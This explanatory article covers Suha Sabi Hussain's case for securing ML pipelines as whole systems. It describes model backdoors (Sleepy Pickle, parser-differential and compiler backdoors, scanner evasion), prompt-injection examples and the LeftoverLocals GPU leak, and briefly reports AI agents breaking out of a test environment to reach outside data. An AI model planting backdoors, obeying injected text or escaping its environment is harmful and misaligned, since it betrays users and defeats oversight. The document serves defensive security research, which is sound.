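# Suha Sabi Hussain on machine learning security as a problem of the whole system

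## What Hussain argues about securing machine learning

Suha Sabi Hussain is a security engineer who works on attacks against machine learning systems. A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples. Much of the research on protecting such models looks only at the model itself, such as which inputs fool it or what attackers can learn from it about its training data. Hussain argues that this is too narrow, because an attacker can also go through the file that stores the model, the code that loads it, the hardware it runs on or the programs that act on its output. In *Incubated Machine Learning Exploits* (2024), a talk at the hacker conference DEF CON, Hussain said that models "are not standalone objects". Engineers build them with a wide range of tools and embed them in larger systems with many interacting parts.

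Hussain has a computer science degree from Georgia Tech and did security research there and at New York University, according to the author page at Harvey, the legal AI company where Hussain now works. Most of Hussain's public work dates from Trail of Bits, a security consultancy that Hussain joined as an intern in 2020 and left in September 2025. Hussain built a tool there for simulating privacy attacks on models, worked on security audits of machine learning software, and contributed to Fickling, a program that finds malicious code in model files and can also plant it.

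Hussain's argument is spread across talks, blog posts, audits and tools, much of it joint work, and no single long piece sets it out. Trail of Bits' *Conference talks & presentations* archive lists four talks by Hussain, two of them with co-speakers. The company's *All Authors* page lists six blog posts by Hussain, and a seventh appears under a separate listing from the internship. The 2024 talk, *Incubated Machine Learning Exploits*, comes closest to a general position. Hussain gave it alone at three conferences that summer, but credits "the team" with part of the work in the abstract for the HOPE XV version.

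### The basic terms, in one camera

A security camera might use a model to classify each frame as "person" or "no person", and send its owner an alert when somebody comes to the door. The *ML pipeline* is the model together with everything that produces and runs it: the photographs that engineers trained it on, the training code, the file that holds the finished model, the library that loads that file, the chip in the camera and the server that sends the alert.

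*Model security* means protection against attacks on what a trained model has learned or how it responds to inputs. For example, a burglar might attack the model in a security camera by wearing a jacket with a printed pattern that makes the camera miss people. *Systems security* means protection of the software, files, networks and hardware used to build and run the model. A burglar could instead attack the system by logging in with the factory password and turning the alerts off, without needing to know that the camera contains a model. The security newsletter tl;dr sec reported a talk in which three researchers from the company HiddenLayer showed how to attack the person-detection AI in a popular family of security cameras.

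A *model backdoor* is hidden behaviour that makes a model give an attacker's chosen output when a chosen trigger appears. The camera might work perfectly until someone comes to the door wearing a particular yellow sticker, and then answer "no person". Ordinary testing will probably miss this because the testers don't know to try that sticker.

*Prompt injection* is an attack in which a language model follows instructions contained in the text or images it processes. Suppose the camera's maker adds an assistant that writes a daily summary of the footage. A visitor holds up a sign telling the assistant to leave the visit out, and it complies. People disagree about how well developers can now prevent this. In a working draft on AI security policy, Eric Rescorla, who writes as ekr (2026), argues that nobody knows how to secure AI agents (models that take actions) completely, and that the best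 current practice is to assume they will misbehave and limit the damage. But in a test that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three of its models in its coding tool. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows these attacks closely, reported the result and wrote that he "would love to believe" it, but was not convinced.

Finally, a *threat model* is a structured account of what needs protecting, who might attack it, and by which routes. For the camera, the footage and the alerts need protecting, and the attackers might include a burglar, a former partner or a supplier who ships a doctored model file. Hussain disagrees with much of the field about which routes to include. For example, a threat model that covers only the burglar's jacket omits the supplier's doctored file.

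### The three takeaways

The fullest statement of the position is the outline on BSides Las Vegas' page for *Incubated Machine Learning Exploits* (2024). Hussain wanted the audience to leave with three points. One is that, despite all the talk of "AI doomerism", the "real monsters" are ML serialization vulnerabilities and "far more familiar concerns". Serialization means saving a model to a file so that it can be loaded again. Some file formats allow a model to carry code that the computer runs on loading, though people tend to think of model files as inert. Another point is that security reviewers can't keep evaluating ML systems as though the model stood alone. The last is that language-theoretic security (LangSec), which treats the inputs a program accepts as a formal language and studies the bugs that arise in parsing them, can help classify and reduce the flaws that appear where a model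 connects to the rest of the system.

Trail of Bits' *Awesome-ML-Security* (2023), a reading list that belongs to the company's team and not to Hussain alone, gives some support to the "familiar concerns". Thirteen of the sixteen notable incidents in its table are failures that any software company could have had. A caching fault at OpenAI exposed the first message of some users' new conversations to other users. Microsoft's AI researchers leaked private data through a misconfigured access token. A reused password let someone take over Meta's and Intel's accounts on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The other three incidents concern the models themselves: the poor choice of training data for Microsoft's chatbot Tay, an attack on Apple's image-matching system NeuralHash, and the copying of a model at the email security firm Proofpoint.

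This evidence is only suggestive, because security engineers picked the incidents from those that became public, and a stolen password tends to leave clearer traces than a copied model.

### From an embedded model to a combined attack

Hussain argues for reviewing the whole system because companies put models inside products. The software around the model is large and varied, and in Hussain's view it gets too little security review. Each model or supporting component a company adds gives attackers a new target.

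The parts also affect one another. A fault in the code that loads the camera's model can change the model's input or behavior, and the model's output determines whether the server sends an alert. Hussain criticizes many published attacks for targeting only the model, which in the words of the outline "limits the potential for exploitation as well as defense". Defenders who study only those attacks don't prepare for attacks that involve other parts of the system.

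Two competent teams can therefore each approve their half of a product and still ship something exploitable. Hussain's outline doesn't describe the problem in terms of teams, but a paper in its reference list illustrates it. The paper, whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *Inserting a Backdoor into a Machine-Learning System*, describes ImpNet, a backdoor by Eleanor Clifford, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues. Defenders usually look for backdoors by inspecting the training data, the model or the training procedure. Clifford and colleagues add theirs during compilation, when a tool translates the trained model into code for a particular machine. The data team could check every photograph and the training team could check every run, and both would be right to sign off. The software team might review the compiler for crashes and memory errors without asking whether it could make the camera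 ignore a yellow sticker.

Hussain calls an attack that chains a system security issue with a model vulnerability a *hybrid ML exploit*. The two can come in either order. An attacker might use a system flaw to compromise the model, for example by breaking into the camera maker's update server and swapping in a backdoored model. Or the attacker might use a weakness in the model to compromise the system. For example, the visitor's sign might tell the assistant to email the week's footage to a stranger, which would work only if the assistant had permission to send email. The examples in the 2024 outline all run from system to model. They are incubated ML exploits, hybrids in which a bug in how a program reads its input lets the attacker insert a backdoor.

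The opposite direction has become more pressing as companies give models tools and permissions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, writes in its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that choices about memory, tool authorisation and delegation between agents play a significant role in "either containing or amplifying" the weaknesses of AI agents. This is close to Hussain's second takeaway.

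An attacker who can get in with a reused password may not need a backdoor. Hussain partly concedes this in the BSides text, which presents the talk as a way to turn ML vulnerabilities into practical attacks "instead of remaining in-the-lab-only PoCs" (proofs of concept). Whether a backdoor is worth the trouble probably depends on what the attacker wants. A backdoored model is useful to someone who wants a camera to overlook one person, but not to someone who breaks into a company's servers to mine cryptocurrency. The camera's backdoor will also keep working after the maker fixes the bug that let it in, unless the maker also replaces the model.

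### Why systems security is not enough either

Hussain argues that securing machine learning requires both model security and systems security, although the remark about familiar concerns could suggest that the industry need only patch its servers and can stop worrying about exotic attacks on models. The BSides text describes the aim as a framework that "bridges the gap between model security and systems security". In a thread on X in September 2024, Hussain said more bluntly that covering either side alone misses a big piece.

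Hussain's earliest Trail of Bits project dealt only with the model. *PrivacyRaven Has Left the Nest* (2020), which Hussain wrote as an intern, introduced a software library for simulating privacy attacks. Its running example is a hospital model that takes a brain scan and outputs only "Yes" or "No" to indicate whether the patient has a brain bleed. In PrivacyRaven's threat model, the attacker can submit scans and read these outputs but has no direct access to the model or the server.

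That is still enough for an attacker to copy the model, which is called *model extraction*. The attacker collects inputs, for instance from public data, then trains a substitute model to imitate the target, and may retrain it on a better-chosen subset. Some attackers want accuracy, meaning a copy that gets the right answer as often as possible, perhaps to avoid paying for the original. Others want fidelity, meaning a copy that repeats even the original's mistakes, so they can study it and plan further attacks. In a sample output from the post, the copy has 80 percent accuracy but 90 percent fidelity, agreeing with the target on 900 of 1,000 inputs.

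Such a copy also helps with *membership inference*, working out whether a particular patient's scan was in the training data. PrivacyRaven extracts a substitute model and combines its outputs with a measure of how much an input must change before the answer flips. Flipping the answer usually takes a larger change for examples the model was trained on, and a second network learns to detect the difference. The third attack, *model inversion*, aims to reconstruct the training data. OpenMined's *PrivacyRaven*, a summary of Hussain's conference talk that year, lists it among the things an attacker could do to the hospital, but according to the launch post, the feature was still in development.

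The demonstration was more modest than the brain-scan example. The post's worked example copies a small network that reads handwritten digits, and Trail of Bits now describes the project as "on hiatus" on its *PrivacyRaven* page. The argument doesn't depend on the tool, though. The attack would work even if the hospital's servers were perfectly patched and its encryption were flawless, because it uses the service exactly as the hospital intended. Hussain advised developers to give users as little as possible, which meant labels only, without confidence scores or explanations. This changes the system to address a weakness in the model, and it makes the attacks harder but does not rule them out.

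Hussain's recent work at Harvey follows the same pattern. Harvey's product searches clients' legal documents by meaning. It converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers placed so that similar texts lie close together. In *How Harvey Secures Embeddings at Scale*, Hussain (2026) rejects engineers' common assumption that nobody can turn these numbers back into text. An embedding is designed to preserve the structure of its input, whereas a cryptographic hash is designed to erase that structure and be irreversible. Hussain cites work by Jha and colleagues as proof that attackers can now reverse any embedding model. This claim goes further than the hypothesis the post quotes from them, which is about translating embeddings from one model's space into another's without matched examples. The hypothesis is still enough to make relying on irreversibility look unwise.

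The defence Hussain describes is almost entirely systems security. Harvey keeps each customer's embeddings in separate storage, encrypts them, limits who can reach them, and deletes them on the same schedule as the documents they came from. Hussain rejects disguising the embeddings with noise, on the grounds that this is fragile and often harms search. The post is a company's account of its own product, written as "we" and without test results. A colleague, Parowski (2026), in *Building an Agentic Security Operations Center*, credits "Chad and Suha" with explaining Harvey's approach. But the reasoning is recognisably that of the earlier work, especially on a common shortcut. Some companies search every customer's documents at once and then filter out the results the user has no right to see. Hussain objects that a bug in the filter would expose everything, and that even a working filter can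 let an attacker infer that a certain document exists. Harvey therefore enforces access limits in the database, before the search begins.

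## Auditing the pipeline from data to hardware, and Heidy Khlaaf's risk assessment

In 2023 Hussain and colleagues at Trail of Bits reviewed the entire ML pipeline of YOLOv7, from the training images to the server that runs the finished model. YOLOv7 is open-source software that finds objects in images and live video. Researchers at Academia Sinica wrote it to accompany an academic paper, and other developers have made more than 3,000 copies of the code to build on.

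The full report, *YOLOv7 Threat Model and Code Review* (Crighton, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023), has nine authors, including Hussain and Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer. The report doesn't specify who did which part, so its findings can only be credited to the team as a whole. Two consultants built the threat model between 30 May and 2 June, and two others reviewed the code between 7 and 16 June. Each half took two engineer-weeks.

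### Building the threat model

The team drew on Mozilla's "Rapid Risk Assessment" and on guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, for threat modelling that starts from data. They read the YOLO papers and the user documentation, then listed every type of data that enters or leaves the system. The inputs included images, videos, camera streams and ZIP archives. They also included files that engineers tend to think of as settings, such as YAML text files that describe the shape of the network, and weights files, which hold the numbers it has learned.

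Next they drew how data flows in a typical case, where somebody trains a model on a dataset from the internet and then puts it on a server that accepts pictures from the public. On the drawing they marked trust zones, which are areas whose parts have the same level of trust. Data that crosses from one zone into another deserves a check. The public internet was one zone, the network around the model another, and YOLO's own scripts a third. For many crossings, the team noted how the receiving side verifies the source. They wrote "None" for third-party code libraries and listed only the computer's file permissions for configuration files already on the local network.

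The team then named six threat actors:

- a user who submits pictures to the finished model
- a supplier of datasets
- a supplier of software libraries
- somebody with a foothold on the network
- somebody with access to the machine itself
- a contributor who can change YOLO's code

Trail of Bits produced the threat scenarios by matching these actors to the parts they could reach. Its blog post, *Assessing the security posture of a widely used vision model*, gives the total as twelve, though the table in the full report has thirteen rows. Six concern the dataset, three the host computer and four the YOLO program. In one scenario, a tool builds a dataset by collecting images from many websites, and an attacker takes over one site's expired domain and serves altered images. In another, an attacker breaks into a program that monitors training and uses it to corrupt the files from which YOLO resumes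 a paused run.

The code reviewers used these scenarios to decide where to spend their time. Several involved files from outside sources, so the reviewers manually read the functions that parse configuration files and download datasets, and gave less attention to the logging and plotting code. They also ran Semgrep and CodeQL, tools that search source code for dangerous patterns, with some rules that Trail of Bits had written to detect misuse of PyTorch, the ML library that YOLOv7 uses.

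### What the reviewers found

Crighton and colleagues reported 12 issues. The blog post's totals differ slightly; these are the full report's.

| Severity | Number | Issues |
|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | Two kinds of unsafe system command; models stored as pickle files, which can carry code; code execution through a configuration file; code execution through a pre-trained model |
| Medium | 2 | Crashes on malformed input; tracing that changes a model's behaviour |
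| Low | 4 | Unencrypted download links; a weak check on video addresses; unzipping of files from any address; a crash when a traced model receives an invalid image size |
| Informational | 1 | No testing framework |

Each of the five high-severity issues could let an attacker run commands on the victim's machine. The team rated eleven of the twelve issues as hard to exploit, meaning an attacker would need privileged access, complex technical knowledge or another weakness.

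The configuration-file flaw shows how little the code checked. A YOLOv7 configuration file lists the layers of the network, each with its type and a few numbers. The program passes text from this file to `eval`, a Python function that runs any expression it receives. An attacker only has to replace the numbers in one layer with a short piece of code, which in the team's example opens a command shell. When a victim downloads the file and names it in the training command, the attacker's code runs while the program is still building the network.

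A careful reader of the file could notice this. But an attacker can put the same configuration inside a pre-trained model, which is much harder to inspect. The team proposed removing `eval` and having the program build the layers from predefined classes.

The tracing flaw needs no malicious file. PyTorch can prepare a model for deployment by *tracing* it, which means running it on an example input and recording the operations. If the model branches depending on the input, the recording keeps only the branch the example took. Suppose a security camera's model brightens dark frames before looking for people. A developer who traces it on a daylight frame will ship a model that never brightens anything, and a daytime test won't reveal the mistake.

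A *model differential* occurs when two versions of what should be the same model behave differently on the same input. YOLOv7's models contain choices that can cause this. The team used PyTorch's checking tool to produce an input on which the traced and untraced versions gave different outputs. They warned that an attacker could use this difference to hide a backdoor, an idea Hussain takes further in work on incubated exploits.

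Crighton and colleagues concluded that YOLOv7 was unsuitable for applications that are security-critical or must stay available, such as autonomous vehicles. The program checked almost none of its input, so a malformed image could cause a division by zero and crash it. It also called functions that could run any command where narrower ones would do. Because it had no unit tests, the team expected it to contain more faults than they had found.

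The blog post extended the advice to "mission-critical" uses in general. It also noted that YOLOv7 is an academic prototype, which nobody should expect to be ready for production. The maintainers never replied to the team, and the faults remained when the post came out in November 2023.

The team based its advice on the code, without a particular product in mind. A carmaker that loaded only files it had made itself and wrote its own checks on incoming images would avoid much of the danger, but it would still have to deal with the tracing flaw and write the missing tests.

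### What a code review can establish about a trained model

The reviewers didn't have time to examine every component of the YOLOv7 models in detail. They wrote that, ideally, someone would compare each component with the academic paper that specifies it. Instead, they checked that the code followed good Python practice, so they could have missed a layer that computed the wrong formula.

More time would have fixed that, but it would not have shown what a given model had learned. A code review can establish who can change a model and how, and it can reveal differences between the model that engineers tested and the one they deployed. But sound and poisoned weights can run on the same code. For example, the reviewers noticed that YOLOv7's instructions link to the training images over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the same network could swap the images. Nobody could tell from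 the code whether a particular model had learned from swapped images, or how often it would miss a pedestrian in the rain.

Khlaaf (2023) had described the same limit a few months earlier in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. Khlaaf wrote that the design of an ML model "determines only how it learns, but not what ...". Finding out what it has learned requires testing the model itself, and the YOLOv7 project included no such tests beyond the check on tracing.

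### LeftoverLocals, a leak in the graphics chip

The YOLOv7 team's list of components went down to the computers that train and run the model, but did not list their graphics processors (GPUs) separately. In January 2024, Tyler Sorensen, of Trail of Bits and the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Khlaaf disclosed a GPU flaw in *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024). They are the paper's only authors, and Trail of Bits credits Sorensen with the discovery. Hussain is not among the colleagues they thank.

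A GPU runs many short programs, called kernels, one after another. Each kernel can use a small, fast area called local memory as scratch space. On the affected chips, nothing clears this area when a kernel finishes, so the next kernel can read what the last one left behind, even if the two kernels belong to different users. According to Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024), an attacker can write the eavesdropping kernel in fewer than ten lines and typically needs no special privileges. To test a chip, Trail of Bits ran one program that filled local memory with a known value, such as 123, and another that looked for this value in local memory it had never written to.

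On one AMD graphics card, the Radeon RX 7900 XT, about 5.5 megabytes leaked each time the GPU ran a kernel. That added up to about 181 megabytes for a single query to a language model with seven billion parameters. The team turned these scraps into text in two steps:

1. The attacker collects fragments of the victim's model, around 80 megabytes of weights. The team took this to be enough to recognise a publicly available model, which the attacker can then download in full.
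2. The attacker waits for the model's last layer. The weights of this layer are too large to steal, but the attacker already has them from the download. The layer's input is only about four kilobytes, so it fits into local memory whole. Multiplying the stolen input by the downloaded weights gives the same next word that the victim sees.

Repeating the second step for each word reproduced the model's answers with a few errors, such as a missing word or the name of the wrong technology company. The team made the demonstration somewhat easier by replacing one of the routines in the victim's software with a more typical one that kept the whole input in local memory.

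The team tested 11 devices from seven vendors and saw the leak on chips from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm. Google then found it on some chips from Imagination. Nvidia and Arm said their devices were unaffected, and the team saw no leak on the Intel hardware it tested.

The attacker must already be running programs on the same machine while the victim uses the model. This probably rules out attacks on many cloud services, which seldom let customers share a GPU, though the team did observe the leak on multi-user Linux servers and on desktop computers. Repairs took a long time. AMD's security bulletin *GPU Memory Leaks* describes a protective mode that the company began releasing in May 2024 and was still extending to more products in 2025. The mode can slow the GPU down, so it is off unless an administrator turns it on.

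LeftoverLocals is good evidence for reviewing the whole pipeline. Failing to separate one user's memory from another's is an old kind of systems fault, but the attackers needed to understand language models to know which four kilobytes to steal. The attack was also easier because the model was public. Trail of Bits disputed the claim that open models are inherently safe because anyone can inspect them, pointing out that these models still run on closed hardware.

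### Khlaaf's framework for assessing risk

Khlaaf's 2023 paper is about harm, much of it involving no attacker. Khlaaf distinguishes *security*, which means preventing the outside world from harming the system, from *safety*, which means preventing the system from harming the outside world. For example, stopping a burglar from disabling a camera is security, whereas making sure the camera doesn't send armed police to the wrong house is safety.

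Khlaaf also separates safety from *value alignment*, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. Khlaaf argues that alignment is, in engineering terms, a system requirement, a statement of what the people behind a system want it to do. Safety engineers look for harm that could follow even if the system does exactly that, as well as harm from failures. Khlaaf objects that AI developers treat alignment and safety as the same thing, and so present a model as safe because it behaves as they intended.

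The contrast is probably too sharp. Many alignment researchers worry about systems that pursue goals their designers never intended, and Khlaaf's own definition of safety covers failures to meet intent. But the complaint does apply to a developer who shows only that a chatbot follows its guidelines, because the guidelines might permit something harmful.

Khlaaf makes similar objections to other borrowed terms. In cybersecurity, a *red team* stages a realistic attack to test whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI developers use the term for prompting a model until it produces something harmful, which Khlaaf would call boundary or stress testing. Some researchers have also borrowed methods developed for hardware, where parts wear out at random and at measurable rates. Software fails because of its design, so counting random failures won't reveal the cause.

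Khlaaf's alternative starts with the *operational design domain*, a description of the conditions in which a system is meant to work properly. The idea comes from automated driving, where a car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in snow. Khlaaf extends it to AI in general with five categories: the application, the people involved, how harm could arise, protected characteristics such as race or disability, and the assets at stake.

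Assessors work through combinations of these categories and write down each *hazard*, a condition that could lead to harm. They then rate the hazard by how severe the harm would be and how often it is likely to occur. One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin cancer classifier whose training data doesn't properly represent some groups of patients, so it may classify a cancer on non-white skin as harmless. Khlaaf rates this hazard 2B, meaning "critical" severity and "probable" frequency. The developers make changes to reduce the risk, rate the hazard again, and repeat until no unacceptable risk remains.

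This approach makes it very hard to call a general-purpose model safe without saying what it is for. Khlaaf wants a separate assessment for each intended use and compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general.

The framework's ratings are its weak point, so it is more convincing as a way to find hazards than to measure them. Khlaaf concedes that estimating the probability of failure in AI systems is an open problem and leaves it outside the paper's scope. The "B" in 2B is therefore a matter of judgement, and two careful assessors could disagree about it.

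### Khlaaf's later work at the AI Now Institute

Khlaaf is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, and has turned to examining who decides how much risk is acceptable. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) discuss the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found formal risk analysis during the Cold War. For nuclear power, Starr recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the routine risks people already accept. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate such risks and leave the decision to society.

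Society has not agreed on such a limit for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have set their own standards instead, and justify them by citing an arms race with China and speculative "existential" risks. They call the result "safety revisionism", in which established terms such as "safety case" are still used but without the rigour that engineers attached to them. They are especially concerned about military systems, many of which they think would fail a traditional safety assessment.

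Khlaaf conceded in 2023 that a limit in deaths per million is hard to apply to a system whose failure rate nobody can estimate. That seems a reason, though, to keep such a system out of weapons and power stations until somebody can estimate the rate.

Khlaaf made the case to a wider public in autumn 2026, according to listings by the AI Now Institute. In *Nature* in September, Khlaaf called for independent oversight of AI companies and meaningful penalties for them, like those in aviation and banking. In a CNN story about whether AI could kill everyone, Khlaaf said that scientific claims must be falsifiable. In another *Nature* piece, Khlaaf called talk of human extinction "fear-mongering" and expressed much more concern about unreliable AI in life-or-death settings.

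That summer OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and reached data at Hugging Face. Khlaaf told Bloomberg that "ordinary security engineering would have stopped this" well before that point, a view close to Hussain's remark about "far more familiar concerns". Better barriers might well have contained the agents, but alignment researchers want to know why the agents went through the gap, and the lack of barriers doesn't explain that. The breakout is also the kind of concrete, checkable event that Khlaaf asks for as evidence.

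### Starting from hazards or from exploits

Khlaaf begins with what a system is for and who could get hurt, while Hussain begins with what an attacker can reach and what they could do from there. For a camera that detects people, Khlaaf's method would first establish where it will be installed, because missing someone at a shop door matters far less than missing a child in a swimming pool. The worst hazard at the pool might be a training set with few pictures of children under water, which involves no attacker. Hussain would look for a hybrid ML exploit, and the search would be much the same in either place.

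The YOLOv7 review is closer to Hussain's way of working, although Khlaaf co-wrote it. Khlaaf's part in it is consistent with the 2023 paper, which treats a security threat as one type of hazard and threat modelling as part of a larger safety assessment. An assessor could write "software infrastructure" in the column for routes to harm without suspecting that a configuration file can open a command shell, because finding that out requires reading the code with an attack in mind.

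The YOLOv7 review's definition of its highest severity rating doesn't mention injury. It covers flaws that could affect many users and have serious reputational, legal or financial consequences, whereas Khlaaf's highest category lists death first. The reviewers rated the division by zero as medium, even though their example was an attacker using it to halt an autonomous vehicle's vision system. On Khlaaf's scale, the rating would depend on what the vehicle was doing at the time.

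## Exploits that combine a software bug with a weakness in the model

Engineers store a trained model as a file, and a program called a parser turns that file back into a working network. A flaw in the parser can let an attacker choose which network it produces. The incubated ML exploits in Hussain's 2024 talk use such flaws to plant backdoors.

### How LangSec sorts parsing bugs

LangSec treats a file format as a language in which only some sequences of bytes are valid sentences. A parser should accept exactly those sequences and reject all others before the program acts on them. According to *The Tower of Babel*, LANGSEC's project page, the approach also helps distinguish designs that programmers can secure from those they can't.

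In *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, Momot, Bratus and colleagues describe two common patterns in such bugs. In "insufficient recognition", a program's checks are too weak to guarantee what the rest of the program assumes about its input. In a "parser differential", two components read the same input differently.

Hussain's outline for BSides Las Vegas uses six narrower categories and gives ML examples for each. Several involve *polyglots*, files that are valid in two formats at once.

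| Category | What goes wrong | ML example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-minimalist input-handling code | The parser can do far more than the job needs | Pickle files, which can run code |
| Input language too complex | The format allows so much that nobody can check it properly | Backdoors inserted through ONNX, a format for exchanging models |
| Differing interpretations | Two programs read one input in two ways | Traced TorchScript models (PyTorch's deployment format); duplicate names in safetensors files |
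| Shotgun parsing | Checks are mixed in with processing | Safetensors polyglots |
| Permissive processing of invalid input | The parser accepts what it should reject | Attacks on restricted unpicklers, which limit what a pickle file may import |
| Incomplete protocol specification | The rules leave cases open | Polyglots of the various PyTorch formats |

The categories overlap, so the list is probably more useful for finding bugs than for classifying them. For example, the outline puts safetensors polyglots under shotgun parsing, but the auditors who found them also blamed an incomplete specification.

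### Pickle, and why an attacker would bother with a backdoor

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and PyTorch relies on it. A pickle file is a small program. Python runs its instructions in order, and they build the model. Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment* (2021), which thanks Hussain among others, explains that this is dangerous because the instructions can import any Python module and call its functions, which lets a pickle file do whatever Python can do. The instructions look harmless because they include no loops, conditions or arithmetic.

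*Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (Trail of Bits, 2024) describes an attack called Sleepy Pickle and answers the objection that an attacker who can already run code on the victim's computer doesn't need a backdoor. Hussain contributed to the first proof of concept, and an intern, Lucas Gen, adapted it to language models.

The company answers that attackers don't know what environment their code will run in, and a sandbox or firewall may keep it away from anything valuable, but the model is certain to be there. Sleepy Pickle changes the model in memory as it loads, and the harm reaches users through the product's ordinary interface. In one demonstration, the team made the language model GPT-2-XL generate the claim that drinking bleach cures the flu. The attack added less than 0.1 percent to the file's size and checked the computer's time zone before acting, so an attacker could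 limit it to a chosen region. In another demonstration, the altered model recorded users' data and returned it to anyone who submitted a document containing a secret word.

Comparing model files won't reveal the change, because it happens only after loading. A scanner might still find the malicious pickle file. In the second part of the post, Trail of Bits described a variant, Sticky Pickle, that disguises its code to evade scanners and copies itself into later versions of the model.

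The examples also support another reply to the objection, which neither Hussain's outline nor the company's post makes. Some parsing bugs give an attacker some control over which model the victim loads but no way to run code. The attacker's most useful option is then to have the victim load a backdoored model.

### One file, two networks

Suppose a camera maker buys a person-detection model from a dishonest supplier. The model's file lists each part of the network by name and says where its numbers are stored. The supplier has listed some parts twice, with different numbers each time.

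1. The maker's reviewer opens the file with a program that keeps the last entry for each name. This produces a clean network, which passes every test.
2. The reviewer approves the file and records its checksum, a short code that would change if anybody altered the file.
3. The camera uses a different program, which keeps the first entry for each name. This produces a network that answers "no person" whenever it sees a yellow sticker.
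4. The checksum still matches, because nobody has altered the file.

The reviewer approved a file, and the maker took this as approval of the network in the camera.

*Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) found most of the conditions for such an exploit in real software. Hugging Face created safetensors as a replacement for pickle. A safetensors file holds only the model's numbers and a description of them in JSON, a common text format. The JSON standard doesn't specify how parsers should handle duplicate names. Hugging Face's library rejected them, Python's standard JSON parser keeps the last entry, and a popular parser for the Go language keeps the first. An independent safetensors reader already used a parser that accepted duplicates.

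The team rated this flaw as low in severity, and its scenario included a hypothetical Go-based reader. A company that used only Hugging Face's library would have been safe. In the outline, Hussain nevertheless calls the flaw a practical example of an incubated exploit. Both assessments are reasonable, because the flaw by itself only makes two programs read the same file differently, and it becomes dangerous when somebody prepares a backdoored model for one of them to load. The YOLOv7 tracing flaw creates a similar mismatch between the original model and its converted version.

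### The safetensors audit

The research group EleutherAI and the companies Hugging Face and Stability AI ordered the audit. Two consultants reviewed the library over five days in March 2023. Khlaaf was one of the report's four authors. Of the ten findings, three were of medium severity, three were low, three were informational and one was undetermined.

The most notable finding was that the library didn't check for extra data after the model's numbers. An attacker could append a second file, such as a backdoored model in the Keras format, and different programs could then load different models from the same download. To demonstrate the problem, the auditors published their report as a file that was both a PDF and a ZIP archive, with four sample polyglots (files valid in more than one format) inside. They also found that the library's tests covered 87 percent of its lines but rarely included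 malicious input.

By late April, Hugging Face had resolved nine of the ten findings. The library now refuses files with extra data at the end. Some other remedies were weaker, such as the one for duplicate names, where the developers improved the documentation. They reversed their fix for the remaining finding, on empty arrays of numbers, because PyTorch and other libraries produce models that contain such arrays. The auditors also advised replacing JSON in a later version with a stricter binary format, and adding a signature and a version number to the start of each file.

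EleutherAI announced the result in a post titled *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. More precisely, the post reports that the auditors found no critical flaw that would let a file run code. This is an important result, but a safetensors file can still hold the weights of a backdoored model.

Moving old models to the new format was risky because the conversion script had to open the old pickle files. The auditors didn't know whether Hugging Face ran the script on its own servers, but they warned that if it did, a malicious model could run code there. The developers added a warning and a confirmation message. In February 2024, HiddenLayer's *Supply Chain Vulnerability Impacts Millions of Users on the Hugging Face Platform* reported a significant vulnerability in the bot that Hugging Face used for conversions.

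### Scanning pickle files, and loading practice by 2026

Trail of Bits built Fickling for people who still have to handle pickle files. It analyzes a file's instructions without executing them and prints an equivalent, readable Python program. Trail of Bits' *Relishing new Fickling features for securing ML systems* (2024) describes a new module that distinguishes eight PyTorch file formats and warns when a file is valid in more than one.

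Most scanners look for imports that are known to be dangerous. Nobody can list every dangerous import in every Python library, and Trail of Bits showed this by uploading a malicious file to Hugging Face that the site's scanners missed. *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), also from Trail of Bits, therefore introduced an *allowlist*, which blocks every import except a small set that the team has checked by hand. The team drew up the list from 3,000 pickle files in popular repositories. In its test, Fickling caught all the malicious files and passed 99 percent of the clean ones. The team made the malicious files by inserting attacks into clean ones, so the result is weak evidence that Fickling would catch techniques the team didn't think of.

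A year earlier, Trail of Bits had called pickle scanning and restricted unpicklers "ineffective defenses". Fickling's allowlist is itself a restricted unpickler, though stricter than most about what it allows, and the company still recommends avoiding pickle altogether.

The scanners have had parsing bugs too. The security company Sonatype found that picklescan, a widely used scanner, could miss malicious files when a ZIP archive gave inconsistent names for its contents. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) reported three more ways to evade picklescan. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-23875 · Pypi · Fickling* (February 2026) described files that Fickling's older safety checks rated "likely safe" even though they could open network connections. Fickling's maintainers responded by adding the missing modules to a blocklist, the method the company had criticised.

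The way people load models had changed only partly by 2026. Hugging Face had planned since 2023 to make safetensors the default format for saving models in its main library, transformers. But in September 2025 Trail of Bits still described the use of pickle as pervasive. *SafePickle* (2026) notes that Hugging Face scans each upload and then leaves users to decide whether to trust the file.

A safe format for the weights also doesn't help when a download includes code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reported in July 2026 that three flaws in diffusers, a Hugging Face library with about seven million downloads a month, let a model repository bypass the setting meant to stop it from running code when a user loaded it.

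### Backdoors that testing cannot find

The camera maker could test the network exactly as the camera loads it. That would remove the disagreement between two parsers, but it might not reveal the backdoor.

Hussain's talk credits earlier work on both halves of the problem. Stevens, Suciu and colleagues looked for exploitable bugs in machine learning software in *Summoning Demons* (2017). Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues designed an image trigger with 300 bits of entropy for *ImpNet* (2022), the compiler attack. Even someone who knew what style of trigger to look for would need around 2³⁰⁰ guesses to find it.

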